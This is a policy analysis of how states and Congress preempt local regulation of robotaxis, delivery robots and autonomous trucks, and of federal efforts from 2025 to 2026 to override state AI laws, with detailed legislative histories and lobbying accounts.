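The light Texas law did not bring driverless cars early. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and only then started in Austin. In 2024 it drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and 5 million in Los Angeles, under some of the strictest state rules in the country. This counts against the claim that companies go first to the state with the lightest rules. It does not show that strict rules attract robotaxis, because Waymo is a California company and presumably wanted to launch near its engineers.

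A company that is ready to expand seems able to do so faster in Texas than in California. In February 2026 Waymo put cars into San Antonio, Dallas and Houston in the same week, without having to wait for a permit. For San Diego, it had approval from California's motor vehicle department in November 2025, but the utilities commission did not approve the expansion until 14 August 2026. Texas cities therefore had less time to prepare, as Dallas's unfinished protocols show.

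Washington, D.C., is the strongest evidence for the companies' view. The District acts as its own state, so only Congress can preempt it, and it still does not allow driverless cars to operate. Councilmember Charles Allen's bill, which had a hearing on 13 July 2026, would allow them with permits, a cap on the number of vehicles and a tax on each mile driven. The tax would pay into a fund for displaced drivers and support the Metro transit system. Allen argued that the District benefits from going second because it can learn from earlier cities.

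The industry mostly supported the bill but warned that the cap and the tax could hold the service back, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Texas cities could adopt neither measure. Local control has coincided with delay in the District, but companies there were willing to accept terms that Texas law spares them. Some disabled residents at the hearing wanted the cars because human drivers refuse to pick up passengers with guide dogs. Others feared that without explicit requirements the cars would be no more accessible than Uber and Lyft.

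The evidence on harm is thinner. Cars blocked emergency crews or whole streets in both Austin and San Francisco. San Francisco's worst nights involved far more vehicles, but it also had a larger and older fleet, and neither city publishes incidents per mile. Austin's experience does show that a city without regulatory power has to wait for somebody else to act. The school district started writing tickets in August, and the recall came in December. This delay doesn't prove that a city with permits would have had fewer violations.

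### Delivery robots where cities kept control

Two cities that wrote their own robot rules got different results. San Francisco's supervisors voted in December 2017 to require permits and to allow only three robots per company and nine citywide, for testing on streets with few pedestrians. The rule restricted Marble's existing service. Washington, D.C., had allowed the robots in 2016, and ten years later robots from the company Coco were carrying Thai food and groceries around the Logan Circle neighborhood, as WTOP's *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026) describes.

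State permission did not guarantee that companies would deploy robots either. Idaho's law went unused, and Amazon's and FedEx's projects ended. Whether a delivery robot could make money probably mattered more than which government wrote the rules.

Harm on sidewalks is harder to measure than harm on roads. NHTSA's reporting order covers motor vehicles, so it produces no national crash count for delivery robots, and most of the evidence is interviews and single incidents. In the best-known incident, in Pittsburgh in 2019, a wheelchair user was crossing a street when a robot stopped on the curb cut, the ramp she needed to get back onto the sidewalk. After she described it on Twitter, the company briefly took the robot off the streets, and strangers accused her of whining. Preemption did not cause the incident, because Pennsylvania's robot law came a year later. Under that law, the city could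 now ban robots from the street, but it could not simply order them to keep off curb cuts.

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities after showing them videos and pictures of delivery robots. The participants felt they would have to compete with the robots for space. These interviews record expectations and don't measure how often robots actually block anyone. In earlier field studies that the paper reviews, robots obstructed part of the sidewalk when they got stuck and got in the way of cyclists on a college campus. Blind participants in another study called the robots "dangerous".

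Han and colleagues also interviewed eight robot developers from companies and universities, who said that companies often deal with accessibility only after a problem comes up. In a city that issues permits, officials can ask about curb cuts before the first robot arrives.

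## How opponents amended or stopped the bills

The easiest way for a city to keep its power over robots is to change the bill before it passes. That takes somebody who reads new bills, knows the committee members and can get to the capitol on a weekday morning. City leagues, unions, insurers and trial lawyers pay people to do this. In Missouri, Amazon and Kansas City both sent former legislators to a hearing on delivery robots. Amazon's lobbyist, Tom Dempsey, had been president of the state Senate. Kansas City's lobbyist, Shannon Cooper, was a former representative who wanted to ensure there was enough liability coverage for accidents, according to My Ozarks Online's *Robots at the door*.

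### Kansas

A Kansas Senate committee introduced SB 435 on 13 February 2020 at Amazon's request. Erik Sartorius, who runs the League of Kansas Municipalities, heard about it from a lobbyist friend, according to the Wired article that the Teamsters reposted. He would probably have found the bill later without the tip, because its official title includes the words "preempting additional municipal regulation" (LegiScan, *KS SB435*, 2020).

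Amazon and the League appear to have been the only outsiders who spoke at the hearing on 11 March. Sartorius (2020), in *Opposition to SB 435*, pointed out that the bill limited a robot's own weight to 150 pounds but not the weight of its cargo. The bill did not require companies to report damage and set no penalties, so he called its rules "merely guidelines". The ban on local rules also worried him because it barred enforcement of any ordinance related to the robots' operation. He asked how firefighters would stop a robot heading toward a gas leak without chasing it to read the phone number on its side. If the legislature insisted on taking this power from cities, he wanted the state to cover them against lawsuits over the robots.

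The City of Overland Park's *Written Testimony in Opposition to SB 435* (2020) relied on the home-rule power that Kansas voters put in the state constitution in 1960. The Kansas Association of Counties and the Teamsters, a union whose members include truck and delivery drivers, also sent written testimony against the bill. Officials in Kansas City, Kansas, complained that the robots would use public streets without contributing to local budgets.

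The Teamsters' Hall (2020), in *Oppose Senate Bill 435*, called for testing before deployment, public reports of every incident, and 270 days' notice to workers whose jobs a company planned to eliminate. Parts of his testimony do not fit the Kansas bill. He objected to robots moving at four times walking speed, or about 12 miles per hour, but the bill's limit was 6. He also asked what "remote support" meant, though the phrase comes from the Texas family of bills and the Kansas bill followed the older family. He had probably adapted testimony written for another state, so opponents seem to reuse text too.

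Five days after the hearing, the committee removed the cities' main objection to the bill and sent it to the full Senate. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Note on Senate Bill No. 435* (2020) records that the committee struck out the ban on local regulation and let local governments prohibit the robots in the interest of public safety. The bill died in the Senate on 21 May, but opposition may not have been the cause. Sunflower State Journal reported that Amazon had reached a deal with local governments before the pandemic cut the session short.

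Amazon returned in 2021 with SB 161, which left out the ban on local rules, and the League became neutral. Then FedEx asked for a limit of 550 pounds and 10 miles per hour, plus access to road shoulders. Sartorius said this went well beyond what he had agreed with Amazon and would raise the force of a collision by 600%. His figure is roughly right for momentum, which would be about six times as high, but kinetic energy would be about ten times as high. Senator Rob Olson, who chaired the committee, thought FedEx's request made the bill harder to pass, although FedEx supported the bill.

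The Senate passed the bill 24 to 15 in February 2022, with both parties split, according to Hutch Post (2022). A House committee then gave FedEx the weight, speed and road access it wanted. The committee also cut the insurance requirement from $1 million to $500,000, added a yearly fee of $50 per robot, and required cities to hold a public hearing before restricting the robots. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Note on Senate Bill No. 161* (2022) shows that the League stayed neutral because it had agreed to the wording on local control. The Teamsters still opposed the bill over jobs and safety.

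The Kansas House approved SB 161 by 75 to 47 and the Senate accepted the changes 22 to 17, but Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the bill. The Lawrence Times' *Kelly pulls plug on electric delivery devices* (2022) reports that she said it didn't make clear who would enforce its rules, asked companies for minimal information and left liability ambiguous. Sartorius had complained about enforcement two years earlier, and the Teamsters about liability. Kelly did not cite home rule in this veto, though she did when she vetoed a bill that would have stopped cities from restricting plastic packaging. The Kansas Legislature's *SB 161* (2022) shows that no senator moved to reconsider the robot veto. Amazon ended Scout's field tests six months after the veto.

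### North Carolina's compromise

North Carolina enacted a delivery robot bill in 48 days. The UNC School of Government's *An Act to Define and Regulate Personal Delivery Devices* (2020) summarizes each version, showing how the clause on cities changed.

| Date in 2020 | What the bill let cities do |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Make no rule on operation inconsistent with the bill |
| 27 May | Regulate reasonably for health, safety or welfare, but not ban robots |
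| 10 June | Regulate time and place until December 2022, then prohibit robots if necessary |

Scott Mooneyham of the North Carolina League of Municipalities told Wired that his group had opposed the original ban on local rules and regarded the result as a compromise. Lawmakers and lobbyists in several states said Amazon and FedEx had seemed open to changes.

The compromise benefited the companies. The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Define and Regulate Personal Delivery Devices* (2020) took effect in December 2020, but cities could not ban the robots until two years later. The power to ban then replaced the power to set hours and places. A city that had already passed a rule on hours could keep it, but a city that had waited might have to choose between a ban and no rule. Amazon and FedEx had both dropped their robots by the time cities could ban them.

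The bill also lost other protections. As filed, it made the operating company strictly liable, so the company would have to pay for harm even if it had not been careless. It required companies to register every year for $250 and let the secretary of state revoke a registration. The law has none of this and requires only $100,000 of insurance. A Senate committee brought back a one-time fee of $250 per robot on 17 June, and a House committee removed it six days later. The summaries don't show who asked for the cuts. The municipal league's stated complaint concerned local rules, and once it had won its own clause, it had little reason to keep fighting over who pays an injured pedestrian.

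Michigan's Senate passed a bill with a similar compromise that year, barring local regulation but letting local authorities ban the robots, with some exceptions. It passed 22 to 16, with only Republicans voting in favor, according to MichiganVotes' *2020 Senate Bill 892* (2020).

### Maryland and Tennessee, where no city testified

Amazon and FedEx dominated the supporters' side of the Maryland General Assembly's witness list for SB 726, which a Senate committee heard on 4 March 2021. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies opposed the bill. State Farm and another insurance trade group, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, supported it on condition that the committee amend it. The state transportation department gave information without taking a side. The list includes no city, county, union or disability group.

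State Farm and the trade group wanted the law's term "personal delivery devices" changed to "automated delivery devices." State Farm feared that people would cite the word "personal" to claim that an ordinary car policy covered a robot's accidents, which could spread the cost across all its customers. The insurers were protecting their own money and probably their policyholders' too. Maryland had already settled the same question for Uber by requiring separate insurance.

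The companies' written testimony also differed. Cleland (2021) praised the bill on Amazon's behalf in *Testimony in Support of Senate Bill 726* and requested no changes. FedEx's Scott Pauchnik asked for a higher weight limit and a sidewalk speed limit of 10 miles per hour, because the bill kept the 2020 version's limits of 200 pounds and 3.5 miles per hour.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Vehicle Laws* (2021) raised the limits to 550 pounds and 7 miles per hour, which gave FedEx all the weight it needed and about half the extra speed it wanted. The law kept the word "personal", which the insurers had opposed. The transportation department had complained that the bill put no roads off limits and had no process for approving robots. The final act banned robots from roads with a sidewalk, a shoulder or a speed limit above 35 miles per hour, and required the state to run a pilot process first.

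Cities did surprisingly well in Maryland's SB 726. The Maryland General Assembly's *Amendments to SB 726* shows that a Senate committee required operators to give each county and municipality 30 days' notice and to file an emergency response plan with the state. The House then required operators to comply with all local ordinances, regulations and rules. The Maryland Senate's *Vehicle Laws* (2021) records the final vote as 46 to 0. The witness list doesn't show why legislators made these changes. City lobbyists may have talked to members in private, or a legislator may have considered the cities' interests unprompted.

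Tennessee's 2026 bill on DoorDash's robot also kept local power without any recorded protest from a city. Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances bill to expand rules for delivery robots* (2026) reports that Brent Westcott of DoorDash told senators that nearly 12,000 Tennessee businesses used its platform and that there had been no "safety critical incidents" where similar robots operate. The committee adopted an amendment that opened bike lanes and roadsides to the robots at up to 20 miles per hour and reaffirmed that local governments may regulate or prohibit them. It then advanced the bill 9 to 0, after members had stressed that no community would have to accept the robots. The article is a short AI-generated summary, so it is poor evidence that nobody objected. But DoorDash evidently accepted the amendment in Tennessee, in the same year that Louisiana took away its cities' power to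 prohibit such robots.

### The union campaigns of 2026

Self-driving vehicle bills met much stronger opposition than robot bills. By early May 2026, proposals to expand use of the vehicles had stalled in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) credits labor groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, which appealed to worries about jobs, safety and local control. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* (2026) adds Minnesota, Missouri and Washington to the states where the Teamsters helped defeat bills.

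Matt McQuaid, a Teamsters spokesman, said the union would fight any bill that lacked a requirement for human operators and "a right for local communities to determine their own regulations" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026)). Robotaxi companies can accept local permits, as the industry's general support for the bill in Washington, D.C., suggests, but requiring a driver in every car would destroy their business, which depends on operating without one.

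In Illinois, the Teamsters opposed a bill for a pilot project that would allow driverless cars and trucks on the state's roads within three years. The union's press release *Polling Shows Workers and Voters Strongly Oppose Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a January survey in which nearly two-thirds of the state's voters opposed allowing any driverless vehicles. It also calls the vehicles "untested and dangerous", which seems inconsistent with Waymo's crash record. The description fits driverless heavy trucks better, because they have been on public roads for a much shorter time.

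It is uncertain how much of the stalling the unions caused. Most self-driving bills fail in any year, and the Teamsters have a reason to take credit when they do. The best evidence of union influence comes from Massachusetts, where Governor Maura Healey's office had planned to legalize driverless ride services in an economic development bill. The office dropped the provision in the spring after the state's economic development secretary met labor leaders, including those of the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) relies on Boston Globe reporting for this account. The secretary said only that hearing from labor, employers and communities was essential.

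The unions have done much worse with bills of their own. The Teamsters want states to require a human driver in autonomous trucks. The governors of California and Colorado, both Democrats, have each vetoed such "driver-in" bills twice, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026). Similar bills failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas in 2025. Alaska's House passed one unanimously, but it stalled in the Senate. Opponents can stop a bill at any step, which helps the companies as much as the unions.

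As a last step, opponents can go to court. On 5 August 2026, Teamsters California sued the state's motor vehicle department over new rules that let companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks. The union argues that the department didn't properly study the economic effects or give the public enough chance to comment.

The industry mostly responds with arguments about safety, growth and the value of a single set of rules. TechNet, which opposes local permits, and the Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, lobbied against the unions' position. Jeff Farrah of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association called the California lawsuit a "last-ditch attempt" to undermine the department's authority. The trucking companies also say there are too few drivers. That would reduce the effect on jobs, but drivers are also best placed to bargain for higher pay when there is a shortage.

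Free-market groups make a similar case. Melvin (2026), in *R Street Testimony in support of MD SB 909*, told Maryland legislators that full authorization would make the roads safer, reduce congestion and bring the state into line with 26 others. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) argues that the union grew by adapting to new technology and is now obstructing it. The point about earlier changes is fair, but those changes still left a driver in the cab.

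### Does it help to turn up early?

Bills pass more easily when no one testifies against them, as with Starship's bills in Wisconsin and Washington, which passed almost unanimously. Opponents who got involved while a bill was still in committee often won concessions, as the League did in Kansas, the county association in Virginia and apparently the trial lawyers in Texas. GM's rivals helped keep the SAVE Act out of other states.

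The outcome for cities is harder to predict from who turned up. Cities kept broad powers in Wisconsin, Maryland and Tennessee, though there is no record of a city opposing the bill in any of those states. Georgia's trail advocates spoke up but got little of what they wanted. Maryland's insurers made a small, specific and sensible request at the hearing and still lost. It seems to matter at least as much whether the company needs the ban on local rules and whether legislators have their own reasons to care about local control.

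Nearly all the successful opponents had interests of their own. Cities wanted revenue and protection from lawsuits, trial lawyers make their living from such lawsuits, and the Teamsters were defending their members' jobs. The union supports local control, but also a state law requiring a driver in the truck, which would bind even towns that wanted driverless trucks. Both positions slow the trucks down, which is presumably the union's aim. These interests don't make the opponents' arguments wrong, and few people without a stake in a robot bill would read it.

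Who testifies affects which problems get fixed. The Kansas and Maryland records list no disability group among the witnesses. Maryland's law requires a robot's identifying number and contact details to be marked in Braille also, but a blind pedestrian would have to find the robot and get it to stop before reading them. In the summer of 2020, Haben Girma, a deaf-blind lawyer, met a Starship robot on a sidewalk in Mountain View, California, that did not steer around her and her guide dog.

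## Federal preemption, from self-driving vehicles to AI

Congress can override a state much as a state legislature overrides a city. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so one federal statute can bar every state and city from regulating a subject. Carmakers and technology companies have sought such a statute for self-driving cars since 2017, and more recently for AI. When a state preempts its cities, the state legislature can still regulate the subject. More is at stake with federal preemption because it leaves only Congress, which passes few laws on technology.

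### The 2017 bills

In June 2017 House Republicans circulated a 45-page package of 14 draft bills on self-driving cars. Reuters, in a report republished by Carrier Management, called the package a victory for GM, Alphabet, Tesla and others that wanted Congress to preempt rules under consideration in California and New York. GM had spent the previous winter lobbying state capitols for its SAVE Act.

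The draft would have barred states from setting rules on the design and testing of self-driving cars. It would also have stopped federal regulators from requiring approval before a car went on sale, an idea the Obama administration had raised the year before. It would have allowed up to 100,000 vehicles a year to be exempt from federal safety standards and kept the crash data that companies gave to regulators confidential. Mitch Bainwol, who led the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, told Congress it should eliminate state and local laws that might "unduly burden or restrict" the cars.

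In September 2017 the House passed a revised version, the SELF DRIVE Act, by voice vote. It still barred state rules on design, construction and performance, but it required manufacturers to send NHTSA an assessment of their cars' safety. Both chambers left heavy trucks out after the Teamsters objected.

The Senate's companion bill, the AV START Act, cleared the Commerce Committee in October 2017 but never reached a floor vote. Its sponsors needed every senator's consent to pass it quickly, and five Democrats refused because they thought its safety provisions were too weak. Trial lawyers wanted the bill to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, which made a lenient federal law harder to defend, though the senators had raised their objections before then. At the end of 2018 the sponsors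 tried and failed to attach the bill to larger ones.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican who led the House panel behind the 2017 package, introduced a new bill with the same name in February 2026. U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require a manufacturer to develop a "safety case" before selling a self-driving car. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not present an unreasonable risk. It would have to explain, among other things, how the system responds to school buses and emergency vehicles and how it obeys local traffic law. The manufacturer would keep it and give it to NHTSA on request, but NHTSA would not have to approve it.

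In return, states and cities could no longer require manufacturers to report serious crashes to them, or prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from making, selling or importing a car that has a safety case.

The second of these is less clear than summaries of the bill suggest. The Eno Center for Transportation says it overrides bans on deploying self-driving passenger cars, but the text covers making cars and putting them on the market, and Waymo runs its cars without selling them. A state that required a licensed person in every car could say it had not prohibited any sale. A company would reply that the state had partly prohibited sales, because nobody will buy a driverless taxi that is not allowed to run without a driver.

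The 2026 bill expressly leaves states and cities their authority over traffic laws, registration, inspections, insurance and congestion. The cap on vehicles that Washington, D.C., is considering might therefore survive as congestion management, and California's freeway ban on Waymo might survive as traffic law. The 2017 draft barred states from using insurance or registration rules to regulate the technology. The 2026 bill does not, so a state could still require expensive insurance.

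The bill offers a substitute for state crash reports. Manufacturers would report serious crashes to a national database and, for five years, the miles their cars drove each quarter. That would let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. State agencies could see the crash data but would have to protect confidential business information. Blocking an ambulance without hitting anything is not a "covered crash", so states could apparently still require companies to report it.

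The federal substitute is weaker than the strictest state rule. Since April 2026, California has required a company to submit a description of its safety case to get a permit, according to *The On-Ramp*, a newsletter from the law firm Venable. A state official therefore sees that description before the cars go out. Under the federal bill, officials might not read a safety case until after a crash.

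Eight associations of state and local governments, including those of the governors, mayors and state highway officials, told Congress in a joint statement that vehicle design, construction and performance should remain a federal responsibility. The AASHTO Journal reported that they wanted state and local governments to keep authority over how vehicles operate on their roads, including the power to act against imminent public safety hazards. California used that kind of power against Waymo in November 2026.

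### Why the transportation package covers only trucks

A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group representing Waymo and carmakers pushed for the bill and unions resisted it. The article calls the bill bipartisan, but all eleven cosponsors on FastDemocracy's list are Republicans.

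Supporters hoped to put the bill into the five-year law that funds roads and transit, which Congress has to renew. On 21 May Latta offered it as an amendment in the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles car safety. According to Venable, members supported the idea of a federal law but said the text needed more work. The committee sent its vehicle safety bill forward without the amendment.

The same week, the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the main funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, by 62 votes to 2. The committee has authority over commercial trucks but not over the safety of ordinary cars, so trucks are the only self-driving vehicles its bill covers. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the main rules, though despite its title, only the committee had passed the bill.

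- The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would have to show, through a safety case, that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.
- A person would have to be on board when the vehicle carries labeled hazardous materials or mainly children.
- Remote drivers would need commercial licenses and would have to work in the United States. Time spent monitoring a truck would count toward their legal limit on driving hours.

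The bill also extends the Transportation Secretary's existing power over state truck safety laws to self-driving trucks. The Secretary can override a state rule that is stricter than the federal one if it has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. The department used this power in 2018 against California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. A future secretary could use it against a state law requiring a driver in every truck, which the Teamsters have been asking legislatures to pass. The Trucker expects conflict with states on this point.

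This is more moderate than a ban on state rules because the Secretary has to judge each state law and give reasons. The bill also contains limits on driverless operation that unions wanted. Both features may help explain the 62 votes, although a $580 billion bill attracts votes for many reasons.

After Democrats won the House in November 2026, Transportation for America and other advocacy groups asked them to abandon the bill. Critics say it would speed the rollout of untested vehicles and weaken truck safety standards. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee, had written the bill with the Republican chairman. Wilson's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that Larsen said there was no time to start from scratch. The Senate had not published its own full bill when it proposed extending the current law to 11 December, according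 to Roads & Bridges' *Senate Proposes IIJA Extension as Congress Buys More Time on BUILD America 250 Act*.

### Section 43201(c) and the ten-year moratorium

The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws was much broader than any of the vehicle bills. In May 2025 House Republicans added Section 43201(c) to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The section would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered software that scores or classifies people to influence a decision, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The House version exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology.

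*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) illustrates the section's reach with a Portland, Oregon, ordinance that restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. The section would have barred Portland from enforcing the ordinance, although no federal law sets a different rule. Hung calls the section "barren of substitute oversight". The vehicle bills, by contrast, left NHTSA's recall power in place.

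The Senate was considering the package under budget rules that let it pass with a simple majority but exclude provisions with no real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of broadband funding. A state that wanted a share of the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Cruz said the condition applied only to a new $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the wording put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk.

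White House AI adviser David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported the moratorium, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged senators to pass it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she withdrew from the deal a day later and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the section. The Senate struck it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

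Hung reads the vote as a clear rejection of the federal effort, but the margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption in general. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once the compromise had collapsed. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that by November Republicans were looking for another bill to carry preemption. They failed to get it into that year's defense bill.

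### The executive order

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order directed federal agencies to pressure the states through lawsuits and money. It told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026. The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose broadband money left over after the networks were paid for. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for grounds in existing law for overriding state rules.

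Both kinds of pressure have legal weaknesses. The task force can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork sold in the state, even though farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. After that decision, a state AI law that applies equally to local and outside companies would be hard to strike down. The funding condition is open to challenge because Congress created the broadband program without any condition about AI, and agencies generally cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorize.

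The order may still influence legislators who want to avoid a lawsuit. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands*, which also covers AI bills, links a slowdown in broad state AI laws to White House pressure and legal challenges. Connecticut scaled back its plans in 2026. Colorado legislators advanced a rewrite of their 2024 act on automated decisions. The rewrite dropped the act's requirements for impact assessments and risk management programs but kept a duty to tell consumers when such technology is used in an important decision about them.

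Colorado is weak evidence for the order's effect, because businesses had objected to the act from the start and legislators had postponed it in 2025, months before Trump signed the order. Other states still advanced laws on the most capable models after the order. New York's governor signed one later in December 2025, and the Illinois legislature passed another in 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

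### Bills that would replace state laws

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a federal law that would set a national standard and preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens", nearly the phrase Bainwol had used about cars. According to Biometric Update, the framework describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, their zoning power over data centers, and control over their own use of AI.

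In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups all found reasons to oppose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but advised Congress not to pass it in that form. The institute wanted it to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies somewhat stronger powers.

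The sponsors' next version, the FRONTIER Act, moved in that direction. Six sponsors, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July. Large developers would have to publish information about risks, and the largest would also undergo continuing assessments by licensed outside organizations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not add their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but they would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors, according to the summary on BillTrack50. Nat Purser of AVERI praised the "narrower preemption" in comments published by Capitol Releases. AVERI promotes independent AI audits, so it also had a reason to support the bill's auditing rules.

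In September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a separate Senate bill to require developers to prevent catastrophic risks, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed this from Reuters and noted that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. By October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, so state AI laws remained in force.

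### What a replacement rule has to cover

When preemption comes with a replacement, it moves a rule from one government to another. Section 43201(c) had no replacement, so it was a nearly pure example of vacuum preemption.

| Proposal | What states and cities would lose | What federal law would require instead |
|---|---|---|
| House draft on cars, 2017 | Rules on design and testing | No approval before sale |
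| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 | Bans on making or selling the cars, reports of serious crashes | A safety case, a national crash database |
| BUILD America 250 Act, 2026 | Truck rules that the Transportation Secretary rejects | A safety standard, people on board for some loads |
| Section 43201(c), 2025 | Nearly all rules specific to AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Rules on developing AI models, for three years | Duties for frontier developers |
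| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Duties on the same subjects |

A federal bill can leave a gap if its rules cover fewer companies than the state laws it displaces. Trahan's office said the June draft would preempt a California law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. That law applies to generative AI developers of any size, but the draft's main duties were for frontier developers. A smaller company would apparently have been freed from the California rule without becoming subject to a federal one. The FRONTIER Act has less of this problem because it preempts state law only on the subjects it regulates.

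Preemption can also leave a gap when a statute cancels state rules as soon as it takes effect, since the agency may need years to write the federal ones. The SELF DRIVE Act partly avoids this because its ban on selling cars without a safety case would apply even if NHTSA had not finished its standard. If NHTSA missed the 2027 deadline for that standard, it would only have to send Congress a report explaining why.

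### How much of the patchwork is conflict?

Supporters of preemption in both fields say that companies face a patchwork of state laws. The argument is strong for frontier AI in one respect, because a company can keep a robotaxi out of a state but trains a model once and releases it everywhere. A California rule on training therefore affects users in Ohio, who cannot vote in California. The federal government also has classified knowledge that states lack and that is needed to test whether a model helps someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Small developers suffer most from many sets of rules, because reading and following a law costs a company of ten people about as much as a company of ten thousand. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office made this point in support of the FRONTIER Act, saying it would let smaller innovators spend their time building technology.

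The number of state AI laws is a poor measure of how often they conflict. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025, and many deal with separate subjects, such as faked political videos or a state agency's own software. Two laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. Nobody seems to have published a count of such pairs.

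The frontier AI laws in California and New York are a good test of whether state laws conflict, since they regulate the same few companies. California gives a large developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. A company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. It still has to file twice and check two definitions of an incident, but that is a modest burden for companies of this size. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and foreign rules through June 2026, found agreement on the broad outline but disagreement over key definitions and scope. Those differences could become conflicts if more states act.

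The cost to small developers is a better argument against laws like Colorado's than against frontier laws. Colorado's law applied to many businesses that used AI in hiring or lending, while the heaviest duties in California's and New York's frontier laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act also limits its duties to companies that spend heavily on AI research, so replacing the state frontier laws with it would help small developers little.

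Most differences in the rules for self-driving vehicles concern permission to operate. MultiState counted 26 states that allowed full deployment in April 2026. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* gives the usual example of a car that is legal in Phoenix but needs different permits in San Francisco. That is a nuisance for a company expanding to a second city, but its robotaxis do not drive between the two. New York's old rule requiring drivers to keep one hand on the steering wheel is a better example of conflict, because a car without a steering wheel could not comply with it.

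The patchwork argument is strongest for trucks, which cross several states in one trip. A trucking company cannot reasonably put a human driver in a self-driving truck at one state border and take him out at the next. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that trucking companies need clear federal rules to grow.

Congress could also remove duplicate work without removing state power. Hung proposes federal minimum standards with waivers for states that want to do more. California's frontier law already lets the state accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule in place of the one it requires, but no such federal rule exists yet.

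## Who drafts frontier AI legislation

Advocacy groups brought the first frontier AI bills to state legislatures. AI companies argued over the drafts, won many of the changes they wanted, and by 2026 were promoting bills of their own. The origins of these bills are better documented than those of most robot laws, because California's committee analyses name the organizations behind a bill and Politico obtained the federal bill that Anthropic had drafted.

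### SB 1047, the vetoed bill

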